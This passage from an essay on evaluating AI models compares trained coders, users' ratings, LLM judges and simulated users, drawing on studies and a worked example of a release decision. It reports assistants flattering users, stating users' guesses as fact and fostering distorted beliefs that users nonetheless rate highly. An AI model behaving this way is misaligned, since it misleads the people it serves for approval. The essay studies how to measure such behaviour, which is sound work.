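The company randomly gives consenting users the old or the new version without telling them which, and picks conversations at random instead of waiting for clicks or complaints. When a conversation ends, the user rates it, describes the assistant in their own words, and then answers a specific question, such as "Did the assistant treat a guess of yours as a fact?" The specific question comes last because it could influence the rating. Coders read the same transcript without knowing the version or the user's answers. A few weeks later, the company asks the user how things turned out, or measures the outcome directly if it can.

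If coders and users judged separate samples of conversations, the results would give only an average for each group. Coders might find flattery in 10% of conversations and 10% of users might report it, but the averages wouldn't show whether both groups would flag the same conversations.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot that collected much of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven applications from five organisations, using both annotators' labels and testers' questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. In field tests of a travel planner, the annotators' labels gave a score of 3.06 and the testers' answers gave 1.67. For an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers, the labels gave 3.58 and the testers'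 answers gave 5.00.

The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps don't show who was right. The testers' 5.00 reflects middling answers about whether the television application was helpful, complete and satisfying. On whether it had revealed spoilers, their score was 0.0, the lowest possible. The combined score matches the median of the five answers, so the 0.0 isn't visible in it. The annotators gave the application 3.26 for breaking its rules, but those rules also forbade withholding harmless information, which the testers weren't asked about. To compare the two groups' judgements, a study would need to ask both at least one question in common.

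### Why satisfaction can't stand in for the rest

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with success in customer service. Three people read 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed at the customer's task, according to checks such as whether the booking database had changed correctly. Of all 150 conversations, 57.3% had failed, so a good rating did not predict success. The raters agreed well (alpha = 0.79), so careless rating doesn't explain the result.

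These raters were onlookers, and a real customer would eventually discover that the flight hadn't been changed. The automatic checks can also be wrong, so they need testing too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customer in an earlier version of the same benchmark, which has known faults. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Some were probably mistaken, but others may have reached an acceptable result that the check didn't recognise.

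Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to it. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me", and a rating given before the message was sent couldn't reflect that regret.

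Good transcripts don't guarantee good outcomes either. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess, either with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly, and in 66% to 73% when talking with participants. But participants who used a model listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than those without one.

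Users often left out symptoms, and they didn't reliably pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The three models, including GPT-4o, are long out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, someone coding only the transcripts would have judged the models successful about twice as often as the users were.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a company tests a new version of an assistant that people use for relationship advice. It collects 1,000 conversations with each version, one per user, and 600 users of each version answer a follow-up question two weeks later.

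| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders found that the assistant stated a user's guess as fact | 12% | 20% | +8 points (5 to 11) |
| Users reported that it did this | 9% | 10% | +1 point (−2 to 4) |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.25 | +0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) |
| Users said the problem had improved | 60% | 60% | 0 points (−6 to 6) |

If the company had only the ratings, it would release the new version. OpenAI relied on such signals when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew days later.

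The users' reports hardly changed, and the linked data can show why. Suppose that, with both versions, users reported the behaviour in 20% of the conversations where coders found it and in 7.5% of the others. An 8-point rise in the behaviour then raises reports by only

$$(0.20 - 0.075) \times 8 = 1 \text{ point}$$

The unchanged outcome offers limited reassurance because 600 follow-up answers per version are too few to reliably rule out a small change. If the company had decided beforehand that a 3-point fall in the share of problems that improved would matter, an equivalence test would need about 4,600 answers per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a change that large.

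Even that might miss serious harm to a few people. The new version adds the behaviour to only 8 conversations in 100. If the behaviour reduced the chance of improvement by 20 percentage points in those conversations, the overall figure would fall by 1.6 points.

The company should therefore have coders reread the conversations where they marked the assistant as stating a guess as fact, rather than run a bigger survey next. If a user wrote that her partner had admitted lying, the assistant was entitled to say that he lied, and the coding scheme was too strict. If most of the added cases are like that, the rise is not much of a problem.

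If they aren't, the company can run a small experiment. Whenever an LLM judge finds that a draft reply from the new version states an unsupported guess as fact, the program randomly sends either the draft or a rewording that leaves the question open. The company then follows up with only these users. If the behaviour reduces the chance of improvement from 60% to 40%, about 95 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simply comparing conversations with and without the behaviour would be misleading, because people who bring the assistant a bitter quarrel may be both more likely to get agreement and less likely to see things improve.

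The same experiment would show how much users like having their guesses confirmed. That preference probably accounts for little of the rise in ratings. To produce the whole 0.15-point rise, confirming the guess would have to raise ratings in the added cases by 0.15/0.08, or about 1.9 points on a five-point scale. The company could therefore probably remove the behaviour and keep most of the gain.

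The company should keep the old version until it has these results, because a small rise in ratings is not urgent. The decision would be harder if the update also corrected a dangerous fault, such as failing to notice signs that a user was suicidal. The company might then release the update with the rewording step switched on for everyone.

### How many raters a score needs

Coders' scores are useful only if they are reliable enough. If one rater's scores have reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

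$$R = \frac{k r}{1 + (k - 1) r}$$

Rearranging gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

$$k = \frac{R(1 - r)}{r(1 - R)}$$

Raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" range begins, takes $3(1 - r)/r$ raters, where $r$ is a single rater's reliability. In the film-recommendation study by Müller and colleagues, $r$ was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness.

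| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 35 |

The last row uses the figure for one lay rater judging endorsement in emotional-support replies.

Few studies use so many raters. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer. That may be enough when clinicians are checking facts against a guideline, but it's too few for rating qualities on which single raters are as unreliable as they were on humanness.

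A company needs 22 raters per conversation only if it wants a dependable score for each conversation. To compare two versions, it does better to rate more conversations with fewer raters on each. Suppose it can pay for 2,200 ratings of each version's conversations, and one rater's reliability is 0.12. With 22 raters on each of 100 conversations, the standard error of a version's average is 0.040 standard deviations. With one rater on each of 2,200 conversations, it is 0.021, about half as large. Each rater should rate conversations from both versions, so that a strict rater doesn't make one version look worse.

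Adding raters makes the onlookers' average more precise, but it doesn't remove errors that onlookers share because they aren't users. The formula holds only if raters' errors are independent, so that they cancel out. If every onlooker thinks a long answer is fine because none of them needed the information quickly, the average will contain the same mistake.

Suppose the view that onlookers share correlates at 0.5 with what users felt. If a single onlooker's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, they correlate with users' feelings at $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.27$. Averaging the ratings of seven onlookers raises the correlation to 0.43, but adding more onlookers cannot raise it above 0.5. To find this limit, researchers need ratings from the people who had the conversations, as Svikhnushina and Pu had for their chatbots.

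### LLM judges

An LLM judge can do much of the coding if it agrees with trained coders. Chi and colleagues found that their two judges largely agreed with trained coders. They recommend using judges to monitor behaviour across many conversations, alongside users' ratings and clinically informed coding.

Predicting what users will like is harder. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a user's profile from scientific papers and tailors reports to that user. It did well in tests with synthetic users and an LLM judge. The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use it for up to 90 minutes each. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the tests had missed, such as applying a detail from one paper to all of a person's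 work.

Balepur and colleagues then asked four LLM judges to predict which outputs users had disliked. The judges had definitions of the errors, six examples and the same background information as the users. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. Judges trained on many users' reactions might do better, but some dislikes had causes that weren't visible in the output. For instance, some users rejected a suggestion because they doubted the assistant could carry it out.

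Agreement with human annotators can hide this weakness. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports that two LLM judges agreed with annotators' choices 59.0% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 47.4% of the time. But the annotators were guessing which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, so the result supports replacing annotators with an LLM judge but gives little evidence about replacing users.

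A judge's accuracy also depends on what information it is given. In the Amazon study, a judge that saw only the conversation and rated how satisfying it felt was little help in identifying failures. Of the conversations it approved, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. For a judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, the figure fell to 20.0%. That judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as the automatic checks did (a correlation of 0.94). It was less reliable for agents with similar success rates, which is often the choice companies face between versions. When two agents' rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

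Müller and colleagues advise treating an LLM judge as a single rater whose scores need averaging and validation. Running the same judge 22 times wouldn't be the same as using 22 human raters, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

### Simulated users

Developers also use language models to play the user, which lets them test thousands of conversations overnight. Zhou and colleagues examined how closely these simulators resemble people. They had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The people were playing a role, and everyone dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

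The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the user gives, how the user asks for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two concern how often the agent succeeds and how the user rates it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

Simulators made the agent's work easier. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those from a simulator running on GPT-4o. People might give only a name and postcode, while simulators offered details before the agent asked and stayed polite when it made mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

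Simulated ratings of the experience were also too high. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three options. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Instructing simulators to behave more like the people in the study didn't solve the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the instructions made one simulator less polite, as intended, but it then expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

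If simulators inflate the success rates of two versions equally, a company that only wants to know which version is better can still use them. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the inflation is equal, because people used only one agent. The Amazon researchers got almost the same result with a second simulator, but they had no real customers to compare either simulator with. Bean and colleagues have some relevant evidence. When they replaced their participants with simulated patients, the models did better, and the results correlated only weakly with those from real people across scenarios and models.

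Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible way to save money, but the human part should be larger for behaviours such as flattery, because a simulator isn't involved in a real dispute and has no feelings that flattery could affect.

### Offline tests and field tests

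Even a test that uses real questions can miss how an assistant behaves in people's own accounts. Most benchmarks send each question to a model that has no record of earlier conversations, whereas a released assistant may draw on them. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), a study from Stanford and Cornell Tech, compared the two situations. The researchers had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

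Nine prompts were requests for recommendations, and on all nine the answers varied more in users' accounts than in the offline test. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The other four prompts were benchmark questions about medicine and ethics. On one medical question, the answers in users' accounts included all four options, some of which never appeared offline.

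The researchers chose those four questions because the answers already varied offline, so the results don't show how much benchmark scores would change in general. Users' memories and histories may not explain the whole difference, since a chat product can also give the model instructions that a direct request lacks. More varied recommendations aren't necessarily worse, and may suit people better. But for a company checking an update, the cause matters less than the fact that the product behaved differently from the model tested offline.

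Wang and colleagues also tried adding invented user profiles or other people's past conversations to the offline test. Profiles produced the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those in the field. They could help a company find behaviour that an ordinary benchmark misses, but a similar amount of variety doesn't mean the answers match those real users get. Pasting in a researcher's prompt isn't natural use, so to code what users actually receive, the company needs transcripts of conversations that users started for their own reasons.

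### Privacy, burden and disagreement

Those transcripts are private, and the most important ones are often the most sensitive. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that classifies conversations and summarises groups of them, so that researchers didn't have to read users' messages without permission. This works for estimating how common a behaviour is. But the privacy rules limited the study to single transcripts, so the researchers could seldom tell what happened to users afterwards.

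The company needs users' consent to follow them up, and those who consent may differ from other users. The company can partly check this by using a tool like Clio to estimate how often the behaviour occurs among all users, then comparing that with the rate among volunteers. If the assistant flatters 20% of all users but only 12% of volunteers, the volunteers' results may understate the problem.

The surveys also take up users' time. NIST's field testers answered 13 questions after each task, which is reasonable for paid testers but too much for someone who has just asked for help with a bereavement. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys. A company can ask each user for a rating and then ask one specific question, with different users getting questions about different behaviours. With five behaviours, each question gets a fifth of the answers,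 so its margin of error is a little more than twice as wide as if everyone had answered it.

Asking about a specific behaviour can change how users see the conversation. Someone asked whether the assistant flattered them may reinterpret an ordinary compliment as flattery. Asking for the rating first keeps the question from influencing the rating, but the question can still bias the answer about flattery. To estimate how many reports are false alarms, the company can ask some users about a behaviour that coders didn't find in their conversation. It should also survey each person only once, or leave their later conversations out of the comparison, because the question may have made them watch for flattery.

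Some false alarms may be the coders' mistakes, and experts can disagree as widely as the three psychiatrists did. Averaging their scores hides their disagreement, so the company should report each coder's figures. Coders may disagree about how common a behaviour is and still agree that it has increased. If a strict coder finds it in 18% of the old version's conversations and 27% of the new version's, and a lenient one finds it in 8% and 14%, both have found that it rose by at least half. If only one finds a rise, the company should look at the conversations on which they differ before relying on either figure.
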